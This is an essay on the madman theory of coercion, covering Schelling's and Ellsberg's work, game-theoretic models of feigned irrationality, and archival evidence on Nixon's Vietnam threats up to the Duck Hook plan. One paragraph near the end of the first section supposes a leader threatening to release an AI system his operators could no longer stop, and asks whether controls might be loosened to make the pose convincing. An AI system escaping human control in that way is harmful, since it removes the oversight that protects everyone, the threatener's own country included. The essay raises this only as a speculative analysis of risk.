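# The madman theory and the risk of leaders posing as willing to unleash dangerous AI

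## What the madman theory claims

The madman theory holds that a leader whom other states believe to be irrational, or indifferent to catastrophe, can make threats that a sane leader could not make credibly, and can win concessions with them. The name comes from Richard Nixon, who hoped to frighten North Vietnam into a settlement, but American strategists worked out the reasoning in the late 1950s, about a decade before his presidency, while they were worrying about nuclear weapons. More recently, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House seems to regard erratic behavior as an asset in foreign policy, with tariffs and military force under consideration one day and ruled out the next.

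Those strategists faced the problem that a war between nuclear powers would ruin the side that started it as well as the other. A rival told to give way or face war can therefore reasonably answer that nobody in his right mind would start one. The economist Thomas Schelling, who did much of the early work on the logic of threats, discussed this difficulty in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He wrote that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether they would defend France. A country hardly needs to announce that it will fight for its own soil, but fighting for another country's is a choice, possibly a suicidal one, and announcing it in advance does not make anyone believe it.

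The madman theory holds that if only a lunatic would carry out a threat, one way to make the threat credible is to have the other side think it may be dealing with a lunatic.

### Threats and the promises inside them

Coercion means getting another party to do something, or not to do it, by threatening harm. A landlord who shuts off the water until a tenant moves out is coercing the tenant. Coercion meant to prevent an action is called deterrence, and Schelling coined the word "compellence" for coercion meant to bring one about.

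Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from acting. A driver who parks across a lane deters the next car from coming through. He has nothing more to do, and the other driver decides whether the cars collide. Compellence is a threat meant to make someone act or undo what they have done, as when the other driver threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves. This is harder, because he has to drive too fast to stop, so that only the parked driver can prevent the crash. He also has to make clear how far the parked car must move and by when, details that a demand to stay put doesn't need.

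Schelling also noticed that a deterrent threat can be far out of proportion to what it protects, because if it works it is never carried out. Such threats work less well for compellence, which means making others act. If someone threatens to throw a large bomb unless other people move, they will not believe him until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. A reputation for madness should therefore be most useful in compellence, where ordinary threats are weakest. Nixon's aim in Vietnam was compellence.

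A threat is credible when its target believes the threatener would carry it out if the target refused to comply. For example, when parents threaten to cancel a family holiday after paying for the flights, their children usually doubt they would do it.

Assurance is the promise, often unspoken, that the harm will not follow if the target complies. People hand their wallets to muggers because they expect the mugger to take the money and go. A victim who expected to be stabbed either way would do better to run. Assurance gets less attention than credibility, though the early theorists were clear about it. Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise to spare him when he complies. A few years later, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he added that the victim has to know what the threatener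 wants and may need to be told what the threatener does not want. Madness looks like a liability here, because the quality that makes people believe a leader's threats may also make them doubt his promises.

### Being mad, pretending, and being thought mad

People who argue about the madman theory often fail to distinguish three things: a leader who is mad, a leader who pretends to be, and a leader whom others think mad. The theory depends directly only on what others think. The political scientist Roseanne McManus starts from this point in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019). She argues that opponents respond to what they believe, so a successful pretense should get the same reaction as real madness. For the same reason, she sets psychiatric diagnosis aside and asks only how opponents expect the leader to make decisions.

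A leader who follows a madman strategy deliberately cultivates a reputation for irrationality, or for indifference to disaster, to make threats believable. A madness reputation is the extent to which others believe, rightly or wrongly, that a leader departs from normal goals or decision-making in ways that make the use of force more likely. A leader can have this reputation without seeking it, or pursue the strategy and convince nobody.

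Schelling's favorite illustration comes from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies explosives to London's anarchists walks past the police every day. They leave him alone because he carries a flask of nitroglycerin and keeps his hand on the detonator. The chemist explains that the explosive protects him only because the police believe he would set it off. Schelling remarked that this belief was useful to the chemist whether he was a fanatic or a faker.

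The police have no obvious way to tell the fanatic from the faker until somebody defies the threat. The fanatic then presses the detonator, while the faker has to either die for a pose or reveal that he was bluffing. This uncertainty makes the strategy both possible and dangerous to test.

The early examples also mix two different advantages. Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister who quarreled with Britain over oil in the early 1950s, received diplomats in his pajamas and wept, and they could not tell whether he understood their warnings. A threat cannot work on someone who does not understand it, so his manner gave him some protection from other people's threats. A psychiatric patient who tells an attendant that he will cut his own arm unless he gets his way is making a threat of his own. The madman theory proper concerns only this second kind of advantage. The examples show that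 the theory's logic is coherent, but they are not much evidence about how governments behave, since Conrad wrote fiction and Schelling admitted that he knew about such patients only at second hand.

### How brinkmanship differs

Brinkmanship is the tactic of raising a shared risk of disaster step by step so that the other side backs down first. Schelling, who gave the standard analysis of it, plainly thought it was different from playing the madman, though popular accounts often treat the two as the same.

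Suppose two people are in a rowing boat, and one says, "Row, or I'll tip us over and drown us both." The other does not believe him, so he starts rocking the boat. Now it might tip over, whatever either of them intends. To take the threat seriously, the other person only has to believe that boats sometimes tip, even if he doubts that the rocker wants to drown. Schelling pushed the idea to its limit with an imaginary box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with a known chance of setting off total war, and the owner cannot switch it off until his demands are met. War can therefore start without the owner ever deciding to start it. A sane person might conceivably threaten a half-percent daily chance of catastrophe, but not certain catastrophe.

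This is why Schelling pictured the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, rather than as a cliff edge from which one might choose to jump. He concluded that it can make sense to keep an enemy guessing, as long as the enemy isn't guessing about one's own motivation. The madman strategy depends on the enemy's uncertainty about a leader's motivation, whereas brinkmanship works by making the situation itself more dangerous.

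In practice, brinkmanship and the madman theory overlap. In History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, the historian Jeffrey Kimball quotes the journalist Michael Kinsley, a former student of Schelling's, recalling an example from class. Two people are chained together at the top of a cliff, and one starts dancing toward the edge. He only has to convince the other that he will accept a greater risk of slipping, which is brinkmanship. But Kinsley then moved on to the madman theory, adding that it would help to seem a bit nuts, because then even a threat to jump becomes plausible.

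A real outburst can be just as hard to classify. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin they would burn, and that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". This could have been a display of temper or a statement about how the rockets worked, and an opponent might have taken it seriously for either reason. When an opponent does make a concession, it is just as hard to tell afterwards what led to it.

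### Where the idea came from

Histories of the theory usually begin with Niccolò Machiavelli, who called a chapter of his *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius* (book 3, chapter 2) "How at times it is a very wise thing to simulate madness". The chapter tells the story of Junius Brutus, who played the fool under the kings of Rome so that they would overlook him until he had a chance to bring them down. Machiavelli recommends this to people who are too weak to fight a prince openly. Brutus made no threats and feigned madness to seem harmless, which is close to the opposite of what Nixon had in mind.

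The modern theory begins with Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst of decisions under uncertainty who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In March 1959 he gave a series of public lectures in Boston on "The Art of Coercion". Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a reprint of the March 10 lecture, describes a game in which a victim can comply or resist, and a threatener can accept a refusal or punish it. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, which gives most threats what the RAND Corporation's summary of the lecture calls a "built-in implausibility". The threatener has four main ways to overcome this. He can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational. Ellsberg held that Hitler not only appeared irrational but was.

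On March 26, Ellsberg gave a separate lecture on that last method, "The Political Uses of Madness". McManus recounts that he described two ways a blackmailer might be convincingly mad. One is to be unpredictable, so that the victim thinks him "at least 1% likely to do anything". The other is to be entirely predictable but want strange things, for instance to care nothing about the losses from war or to accept nothing short of total victory. Later scholars call these extreme preferences, meaning consistent goals that give unusually little weight to the losses from war or unusually great weight to the issue at stake. A leader with such preferences can still be rational in the economist's sense.

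Ellsberg did not intend any of this as advice. He wrote in his 2017 memoir that he never imagined the approach would appeal to an American leader and never thought it remotely advisable, and he told McManus by email that he had meant to warn how America's adversaries might behave. He also doubted that Nixon had got the idea from him. He made these statements almost sixty years after the lecture, so they deserve some caution, but the surviving evidence from the time is compatible with them. In *To the Editors of the CRIMSON*, Ellsberg complained that Harvard's student newspaper had misreported one of the lectures. He insisted that all six were abstract analysis and that he had drawn no policy lesson for the Berlin crisis from the example of Munich. According to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *“Madman Theory” in War*, the madness lecture dealt with Hitler's use of perceived irrationality,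 an example far better suited to a warning than to a recommendation.

Schelling's position was more mixed. He thought a government could get "a little credit" for seeming impulsive, and that a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable might discourage small provocations. Even President Kennedy sounded impulsive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when he promised to answer any missile launched from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union, which was inconsistent with his own policy of measured response. But Schelling did not want American security to rest on guesses about a president's temper. Mossadegh or the anarchist might manage with character alone, he wrote, "but not the American government", because a government that has to look responsible cannot keep looking reckless about its gravest decisions. For what the United States was spending on defense, he thought it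 should get something "less idiosyncratic". He preferred arrangements that remove the choice, such as burning the bridge behind one's own army, or stationing troops where an attacker could not avoid killing them.

The futurist Herman Kahn suggested in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) that to "look a little crazy" might be an effective way to make an adversary stand down. Kimball, who has studied these writings with Nixon in mind, could find no civilian strategist who advocated a madman strategy in the late 1950s. He also denies that these strategists invented it, and in History News Network he traces the principle to a Hittite king who threatened to destroy a hostage-taker and his whole land. That definition seems too broad, because a king whom everyone believes able and willing to carry out such a threat has no need to seem unhinged.

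### What would count as success

A madman strategy succeeds if it brings concessions that the leader would not otherwise have won, and if those concessions are worth more to him than what he loses by using it. Schelling defines winning as gaining by the standard of one's own values, so doing more harm to a rival than to oneself does not count. A leader who frightens a neighbor into a better trade deal may well be worse off if his threats also lead his allies to rely on him less.

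The first half is hard to observe because nobody sees what the target would have done otherwise. Successful deterrence looks the same as a rival who never meant to attack. Compellence leaves a visible event, but the event can have several causes. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the West stayed out. Schelling explained that decision by Soviet strength and the likelihood of a Soviet military reaction, which doesn't depend on anybody in Moscow seeming mad. Leaders with a reputation for madness often command large armies too. They may also pick more fights, or harder ones, than other leaders do, so simply comparing their records with everyone else's could mislead in either direction. The answer also depends on what "mad" means. McManus argues that nobody can say what would count as a valid test of the theory until that is settled, and she warns that her own case studies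 cannot isolate the effect of a leader's reputation from other factors.

The harms are no easier to measure, because the largest is the risk of a war that usually doesn't happen. As Schelling pointed out, surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. A leader who bluffs through five crises without a war may have been running small risks or may have been lucky, and five crises are too few to tell which. Archives come closest to showing the mechanism at work when they record what a target's officials told each other about the leader threatening them. Statistics and experiments provide less direct evidence, but they allow a comparison with leaders who seemed sane.

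The same question arises with artificial intelligence. Some AI systems might be dangerous in the sense that their operators could not reliably control them and they could cause catastrophic harm. Suppose a leader threatened to release such a system unless his rivals gave way. Releasing it would mean giving it enough access, authority or freedom that its operators could no longer be sure of stopping it. The disaster would reach his own country too, so the threat would sound like a bluff, just as a threat of nuclear war does. Could he make it believable by seeming not to care what happened, or by seeming to think that the AI ought to be in charge? Would the concessions be worth having? And could the pose lead to a real release, for instance because his subordinates loosened the controls to make it convincing? This is all hypothetical, and the record of nuclear crises bears on it only by analogy.

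## How perceived madness can win or lose a bargain in theory

A target may give in to a threat it thinks is probably a bluff if it finds the risk of defying the threat worse than complying. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) called the tipping point in such a choice the "critical risk". For a threat, this is the probability of punishment above which the target does better to comply than to resist.

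Suppose a target would lose 20 units by complying with a threat, 100 if it resisted and was punished, and nothing if it resisted and the threatener backed down. If it puts the probability of punishment at *p*, its average loss from resisting is 100*p*, so it complies if *p* is above 0.2. It would therefore comply even if it thought there was a 75% chance that the threat was a bluff.

The critical risk here is what the target would lose by complying divided by what it would lose if punished. It falls to 0.1 if the threatener asks for half as much, or to 0.02 if he instead threatens something ten times worse. This is one reason nuclear threats tempt people who would never carry them out.

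A sane leader who would lose by punishing starts with a *p* close to zero. Both forms of madness that Ellsberg described in 1959 raise it. Unpredictability raises it only slightly, by giving the leader a small chance of doing anything at all. In this example, a 1% chance is too small to help him, because it only supports demands that reduce the target's payoff by less than 1. Abnormal payoffs can raise *p* much more. A leader who doesn't mind a war, or who cannot bear to lose the issue at stake, would always rather punish than accept a refusal, so the target would only doubt whether he really has those preferences.

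A threat can be credible even if the payoffs are not very abnormal. *Credible Threats* (2025) considers a game in which one player can split some money by keeping 7 and leaving 13 for the other, or grab 17 and leave 3. If he grabs the 17, she can accept the 3 or punish him, which leaves both with nothing. If she cares only about money, she takes the 3, so her threat to punish him is empty. But if the threat has led her to expect the 13, the grab frustrates her, and she may give up the 3 to hurt him. If he believes this, and she believes that he does, the threat becomes credible. Ordinary anger is enough in this game, where punishing him costs her only 3, but it is much less clear that anger would be enough if punishing him meant nuclear war.

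### When complying does not buy safety

So far the target has been able to buy safety by complying. Now let *q* be the chance that the leader attacks anyway, leaving the target with a total loss of 100. Complying then costs 20 with probability 1 − *q* and 100 with probability *q*, which averages 20 + 80*q*. The target complies only if 100*p* is greater than that, or

*p* > 0.2 + 0.8*q*.

Compare a leader who seems slightly mad with one who seems very mad:

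| | Slightly mad | Very mad |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack if the target resists (*p*) | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Chance of attack if the target complies (*q*) | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Average loss from resisting | 35 | 70 |
| Average loss from complying | 24 | 72 |
| The target's better choice | Comply | Resist |

The second leader is twice as frightening as the first but gets nothing. The largest demand that each could win, as a share of the cost of punishment, is (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*). The slightly mad leader could ask for almost 32 and the very mad one for about 14. If the very mad leader could lower his *q* to 0.05 while keeping his *p* at 0.7, he could ask for 68. Fear can therefore help a leader, but the target has to be much more afraid of refusing than of complying.

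This is the commitment problem, in which a leader can't convince others that he will keep a promise, here the promise to leave a compliant target alone. Sane leaders face it too. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* point out that a threat burdens its maker if it fails, whereas a promise burdens him if it succeeds. A leader who has just won a concession therefore has a new reason to break his word. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2019) finds harm from reputations for madness in her statistics on disputes and attributes it to this problem.

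Ellsberg's two forms of madness affect *q* differently. Someone who might do anything might also attack a target that has complied. If his unpredictability adds as much to *q* as to *p*, it gives the target no reason to comply. Indifference to the costs of war has a similar drawback, because it also makes an unprovoked attack more likely. Caring intensely about one issue is safer, because a leader who has been given what he wants has no further reason to attack. McManus bases her typology of madness partly on this difference.

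In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017), the economist Sandeep Baliga compares a mad leader to an employer who pays people at random, which gives nobody a reason to work harder. To be useful, a madman would have to do something crazy when others defy him and be accommodating when they obey, and Baliga concludes that such a man is no longer mad. He adds that North Korea has noticed what happened to Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up Libya's nuclear program and was later overthrown and killed. Baliga's argument seems right about unpredictability but weaker against extreme preferences, since a fanatic about one province could well meet his conditions without being clever.

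Ellsberg had worked out much of this for nuclear war. In *The Crude Analysis*, the Soviet government chooses between waiting and striking first, and the critical risk is the probability of an American attack at which it would be indifferent between the two. The formula is

critical risk = (peace − striking first) / (peace − being struck first),

where each term is the value of that outcome to Moscow. Put peace at 0, striking first at −60 and being struck first at −100, and the critical risk is 0.6. Moscow much prefers peace to a war that it starts. Yet if it came to think an American attack more than 60% likely, it would do better to strike. Ellsberg concluded that deterrence can fail however bad the punishment looks compared with peace, if the other side is sufficiently sure that the attack is coming anyway. He listed impulsive or erratic behavior among the things that could upset an American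 estimate that Moscow was safely deterred.

Schelling made the related point that an enemy needs a tolerable way out, or he may react like a trapped lion. A threat of all-out retaliation also gives anyone who plans to defy it a reason to start with an all-out attack, because he can expect no worse punishment for doing so.

Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus argue in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017) that a threat doesn't always need a convincing promise to go with it. They model a negotiation in which threats convince an adversary that a state will fight if challenged, and assurances convince it that the state won't attack if left alone. There is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Within that range, a threat raises the least that a state will accept and so gets it a better deal. Assurances matter only where war would break out without them, which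 can happen under two conditions. The sides may put too little value on compromise, so that getting half of what they want is hardly worth having. Or power may be shifting, so that a settlement now would leave one side weaker in a later dispute.

Conceding a fishing zone might leave the target as strong as before, but handing over its border forts would make the next demand harder to refuse, even if the leader making it is sane. A reputation for madness should therefore damage a leader's bargaining position most when complying would disarm the target. A leader can also do well for a time by making false promises that are believable. Kydd and McManus discuss such false assurances, and the 1938 crisis over the Sudetenland is one of their cases.

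### The threat that leaves something to chance

Brinkmanship relies on what Schelling called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his imaginary roulette box, the spinning wheel supplies the *p* of the example above, the chance of disaster if the target holds out. The owner can stop the wheel once he has what he wants, so *q* is close to zero, but a leader cannot switch off his temper in the same way.

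The device works only if the threatener can tolerate the risk himself. Suppose he would gain 20 if the target gave in and lose 100 in a war. He can create a single chance *r* of war, and the target will give in if war doesn't break out. The gamble is worth taking if 20(1 − *r*) is more than 100*r*, so *r* must be below one in six, or about 17%. The target would run a risk of up to 20% to avoid giving in. If both sides know this, the target can expect to outlast him, so he would do better not to start.

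Now suppose the target believes, rightly or wrongly, that he would lose only 50 in a war. The target will think him willing to run a risk of up to 29%, which is more than it will run itself, so it should give way. A reputation for extreme preferences can decide who wins at brinkmanship, although brinkmanship does not require anyone to look mad.

*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) extends the idea to conventional warfare. It models two states in a crisis over something that matters to both, but not enough for either to launch a nuclear first strike on purpose. They may still fight with conventional weapons, and that fight might get out of control. The forces each side deploys therefore affect the risk of nuclear war as well as the balance on the battlefield. Both governments in this model can be entirely sane, so when a frightened opponent backs down, that does not by itself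 show that a leader's apparent madness was the cause.

### Why the reputation is hard to fake

If a reputation for madness can win concessions, sane leaders have a reason to seek one, and their opponents know this. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much this matters.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 leaders, 50 are mad. All 50 carry out some alarming provocation, and so do 285 (30%) of the 950 sane leaders. An opponent who sees a provocation is therefore facing one of 335 leaders, 50 of whom are mad, so his belief that this one is mad should rise from 5% to about 15%. If every sane leader did the same, the opponent would learn nothing from a provocation, and his belief would stay at 5%.

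In the simplest case, mad leaders always punish a refusal, sane ones never do, and complying brings safety. A 15% chance that the leader is mad then makes *p* 0.15, which is below the critical risk of 0.2 in the first example, so the target resists. The provocation works only if no more than 200 of the sane leaders, or about 21% of them, imitate the 50 mad ones, because 50 out of 250 is exactly 20%.

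When few leaders feign madness, targets give in, which encourages more leaders to try it, until targets start to resist and some of the imitators give up. The number of imitators should settle where a target is just undecided between complying and resisting. This is idealized, since no foreign ministry knows what share of leaders are faking. But it explains why the trick works less well once it is well known, and why a leader who wants to stand out from the imitators needs to do something that most sane leaders would not. If he is sane, the act also harms him, which reduces his overall gain.

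### Models with a crazy type

Game theorists turned this reasoning into a standard tool. They assume that a player is almost certainly rational but could be a "crazy type" who follows a fixed rule regardless of the consequences. Then they work out what a rational player who knows others have this doubt will do.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, published the best-known versions of this argument in 1982. They considered a chain store with branches in a series of towns, each with a local rival deciding whether to open a competing store. A price war costs the chain more than tolerating the rival. If the rivals are certain the chain's owner is sane, the chain can't build a reputation for toughness. It won't fight in the last town, because it has nobody left to impress. The rival in the town before can work this out, so fighting there is pointless too,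 and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. But if there is a small chance that the owner simply enjoys price wars, a sane owner can fight early on to keep that doubt alive. The rivals expect this, so they mostly stay out until near the end.

Here a slight suspicion of madness is very profitable for the chain. The result depends on a long series of challengers, who each play once and see what happened to those before them. It also requires that only the chain's character be in doubt. The crazy owner attacks only rivals who enter, so complying with him is safe and the commitment problem doesn't arise. Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, mention an early application to a dominant power facing one challenger after another. The model suits that case better than a single showdown between two states.

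Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo studied whether a madman strategy helps a country in a single showdown. Their introductory example has two countries, A and B. Country A can keep the peace or attack. If it attacks, B can surrender or retaliate, and if B retaliates, A either accepts an armistice or goes to total war. A sane A always prefers the armistice, while a crazy A always attacks and goes to total war if B retaliates. B gets 1 from surrendering, *w* from an armistice and 0 from total war, where *w* is larger if B is militarily stronger. If each country knew the other was sane, B would retaliate against any attack, so A would keep the peace.

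If *w* is 1.1, B has very little to gain by fighting. It should retaliate only if it is at least 91% sure that A is sane, so its critical risk is about 9%. If B thinks before the dispute that there is a 1% chance that A is crazy, a sane A attacks about 10% of the time. At that rate, an attack raises B's suspicion from 1% to 9%, where B is undecided, and B retaliates about 91% of the time. The countries go to war in about 10% of disputes, although A is crazy in only 1% of them. Roughly nine in ten of those wars are between two sane governments.

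A sane A gains nothing from this, because B retaliates just often enough to make attacking no better for A, on average, than staying at peace. If a sane A attacked more often, its attacks would be less convincing as a sign of madness, and B would always retaliate.

Pretending to be mad works if the suspicion is strong to begin with. If B had initially seen a 10% chance that A was mad, it would surrender even if every sane A attacked, because an attack would leave its belief at 10%, still above the critical 9%. So a leader can expect little from the strategy unless others already suspect the leader of being mad.

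The size of the effect depends heavily on setting *w* to 1.1. If *w* is 2, B's critical risk is 50%, a sane A attacks only about 1% of the time, and the chance of war drops to about 1%. A small doubt about a leader's sanity greatly raises the chance of war when the target was already close to giving in.

Acharya and Grillo's full model allows for bargaining. After an attack, B makes an offer, which A can accept or reject. The crazy type of A accepts nothing below a certain share, but that share still leaves B better off than an armistice would. The whole result depends on this assumption. Acharya and Grillo note that if the crazy type demanded so much that B preferred an armistice, B would never make the offer, and a sane A would have no reason to imitate him. Once A accepts, the dispute is over, so B can permanently satisfy even the crazy type. In the terms used above, *q* is zero, so the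 model leaves out what defeated the very mad leader in the table.

McManus criticizes models like this one for relying on narrow definitions of madness and particular assumptions about how bargaining works. The criticism is fair, but a broader definition would not obviously have produced a clearer answer, and the assumptions at least show what kind of madness would be useful.

### Toughness that is real

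Bayes' rule is an obstacle for leaders who fake madness. A leader who really would rather fight than accept a poor offer doesn't have to pretend, and some theorists have asked whether such people would do well over the long run.

*A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (Little and Zeitzoff, 2017) adapts a standard bargaining model so that players' feelings about conflict can differ from their material interests. Players who end up with more resources reproduce more, so the feelings that bring in resources come to prevail over generations. Being "irrationally" tough, which includes turning down a low offer when fighting would be even worse, wins a player better bargains but also leads to more wasteful fights. Given this trade-off, evolution may favor people who are tougher than their material interests would justify.

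The model's result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that toughness affects what others offer, since a hidden willingness to fight would lead to fights without better bargains. The second is that success spreads the trait over many generations. Governments don't reproduce, and a leader who pretends to be tough for a few years in office differs from a population whose members were born tough. The model gives a reason why intransigence might be common, but it doesn't show that leaders should adopt it.

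*Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) reaches a similar result for small groups, such as the countries of one region. Evolutionarily stable players, those that no rival type can displace, fight rather than accept some peaceful divisions that ordinary self-interested players would accept. One explanation is that in a small group, a player can benefit from being poorer if its neighbors are poorer still. Schelling counted only gains by a player's own values as winning, so by his standard many of these fights would be losses.

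### When both sides play mad

The discussion so far has assumed a rational target that must judge whether the threatener is mad. But the target can also try to seem mad. It may refuse a reasonable offer, or promise to fight to the last man, in the hope that the other side will reconsider.

In Acharya and Grillo's full model, both countries might be crazy. The crazy type of B makes one insultingly low offer and goes to total war if A rejects it. Each sane government has two opposing motives. The reputation motive is to look crazy to get a better settlement, though a government that pretends too often stops being convincing. The defense motive is to stand firm so that the other side doesn't find pretending too easy. When a government's reputation for madness declines, the reputation motive makes it more cautious, while the defense motive makes it more aggressive to compensate.

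The outcome depends on what each side initially believes about the other. If B is quite likely to be crazy, a sane A leaves it alone, so a reputation for madness can deter attacks. If A is quite likely to be crazy and B is almost certainly sane, A attacks and B makes concessions to stop it, so the madman strategy succeeds. If both are almost certainly sane, both sometimes pretend to be crazy, some of their disputes turn into wars, and A does no better than if it had kept the peace. A would be better off if it could commit to pretending less often, but nobody would believe such a promise. B always does worse than it would have done at peace.

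The last of those cases is probably the most relevant to relations between established governments, which rarely have strong grounds for thinking each other insane. It is also the least encouraging for anyone who hopes to gain an advantage by seeming mad.

In 2000, the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul studied a slower version, in which two people are dividing something valuable and either might be a stubborn type who insists on a fixed share and will wait forever for it. A sane bargainer who reveals that he is sane has to accept what the other insists on, so sane bargainers pretend to be stubborn and wait. The longer neither gives in, the more each suspects that the other really is stubborn, until one of them concedes. The delay hurts both. The advantage goes to whoever is more patient, or whoever seemed more likely to be stubborn at the start. Because delay is the only harm in this model,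 it is a reasonable picture of a strike or a trade dispute. In a nuclear crisis, waiting may itself carry a risk of war, and the contest is then much closer to one in which both sides raise a shared risk of disaster until one gives in.

The figures from the Bayes example show roughly how often pretenders would meet. If 5% of leaders are mad and 30% of the sane ones imitate them, about a third of all leaders act mad. In random pairings, both leaders would act mad about 11% of the time. In 72% of those cases, both are sane and pretending. Both are actually mad in only about 2%.

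A target that fears an attack whatever it does can also attack first. When two governments both cultivate a reputation for recklessness, each raises the other's estimate of the chance of an attack, and each can see that the other now has more reason to strike early. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Ellsberg thought the interaction mattered most when both sides' critical risks were low. His example was a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Because the missiles would have been easy to destroy and most useful in a first strike, Moscow would have had more reason to expect an American attack and would have needed less certainty of one before launching its own. A reputation for madness could produce the first effect, a greater expectation of attack, without any new missiles.

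## Nixon's madman strategy in the archives, 1969 to 1973

The phrase "madman theory" comes from *The Ends of Power*, the 1978 memoir of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's White House chief of staff. Haldeman described a private talk during the 1968 campaign in which Nixon told him, "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob" (quoted in Seitz and Talmadge, *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, 2020). Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to stop the war. His aides would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that they couldn't restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

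One memoir is thin support for such a famous quotation. Haldeman was recalling a conversation from ten years earlier, with a co-author's help, and he had since gone to prison for his part in the Watergate cover-up. The historian Jeremi Suri asked Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser, about the theory over lunch more than 35 years later. According to Suri, in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*, Kissinger denied that there had ever been a madman theory in operation.

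Kissinger had spoken differently in private in 1972, when he told a Pentagon official, Gardner Tucker, that the president's strategy in Vietnam and the Middle East had been to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'" and might go much further. The record of that conversation appears in the National Security Archive's *The Movement and the “Madman”* (2023), a collection of declassified papers that Kimball assembled with William Burr, an analyst at the Archive. It deserves more weight than either man's later account because it was written at the time for a secret file. It can't confirm Haldeman's wording, and Kissinger rarely mentioned the idea in other discussions that have come to light, but it shows that Haldeman didn't simply invent the strategy.

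Nixon could have taken the idea from his years as Eisenhower's vice president rather than from Ellsberg or Schelling. Many Republicans believed that Eisenhower had ended the Korean War in 1953 by threatening China with nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower believed it too. In 1965 he told President Johnson that he had sent such a warning through Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister. A State Department official looked for the message and found nothing so specific. According to his own notes, John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told Nehru only that the United States would probably make a stronger military effort if the armistice talks failed. Burr and Kimball doubt that the warnings mattered much to Mao, so Nixon may have been imitating a threat that had little effect.

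Nixon also admired Khrushchev. Kimball, writing for History News Network, quotes Nixon as saying that the Soviet leader's reputation for rashness "scared the hell out of people". But Nixon had watched Khrushchev pound tables in Moscow and decided that the rages were for show.

### Feints and warnings

On January 27, 1969, a week after taking office, Nixon had lunch at the Pentagon with Kissinger, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They discussed military moves that might "jar" the North Vietnamese into being more forthcoming at the Paris peace talks. Wheeler's staff later drew up a list of operations that the United States could carry out or pretend to prepare. One was a blockade of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. Another, "technical escalation", would have sent experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on a visible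 trip to the Far East while diplomats dropped hints. Laird told Kissinger that the disadvantages impressed him more than the advantages. Kissinger asked for something less conspicuous, according to Burr and Kimball's *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (2002).

In March, American bombers began secretly attacking North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia. That month Kissinger sent Nixon a paper, probably drafted by his aide Morton Halperin, on how to get Moscow to pressure Hanoi. It recommended making the Soviets worry that "we are losing our patience and may get out of control".

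The first public test of the new president's temper came on April 15, 1969, when North Korean fighters shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane over the Sea of Japan and killed all 31 people on board. Nixon considered bombing a North Korean airfield, but instead sent warships to the area and resumed the flights with fighter escorts. He may have had good reasons, including the war already under way in Vietnam. But his limited response gave Moscow and Hanoi a reason to doubt that he would go to extremes.

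That spring the Navy shipped 1,000 mines to Subic Bay in the Philippines, and carrier pilots practiced laying them, so that Hanoi would think the Americans were about to close Haiphong. The National Security Archive judges that the feint failed to intimidate North Vietnam. But two Senate investigators who came across the mines in August didn't believe the Navy's explanation and warned their committee that Nixon might be planning to widen the war.

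On July 15, 1969, Nixon asked Jean Sainteny, a Frenchman with contacts in Hanoi, to deliver a spoken warning. If the peace talks had produced no solution by November 1, the anniversary of Johnson's halt to the bombing of the North, Nixon would turn to "measures of great consequence and force" and use "any means necessary". Kissinger repeated the deadline to a North Vietnamese negotiator in Paris in early August. Nixon told the Romanian president, Nicolae Ceausescu, that he didn't make idle threats, probably expecting him to pass this on. On September 27, Nixon made a prearranged call to Kissinger during Kissinger's meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kissinger then told Dobrynin that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks.

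A runaway train is an image of brinkmanship more than of madness, but Nixon and Kissinger mixed the two freely. They also sent Moscow a message that undercut both. In May, Kissinger had told Dobrynin that Nixon would accept any political system in South Vietnam, provided there was a "fairly reasonable interval" between an agreement and the change. The next month, Nixon announced that 25,000 American troops were coming home. A leader with extreme preferences about Vietnam would presumably have cared who governed it, even after such an interval.

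### Duck Hook

The threat had a real plan behind it. In July, naval officers prepared a 50-page plan, which they called Duck Hook, to mine Haiphong, with versions using one, two or three aircraft carriers. Kissinger's staff decided that mining would not be enough, and by early October the plan included bombing cities and industry in the North.

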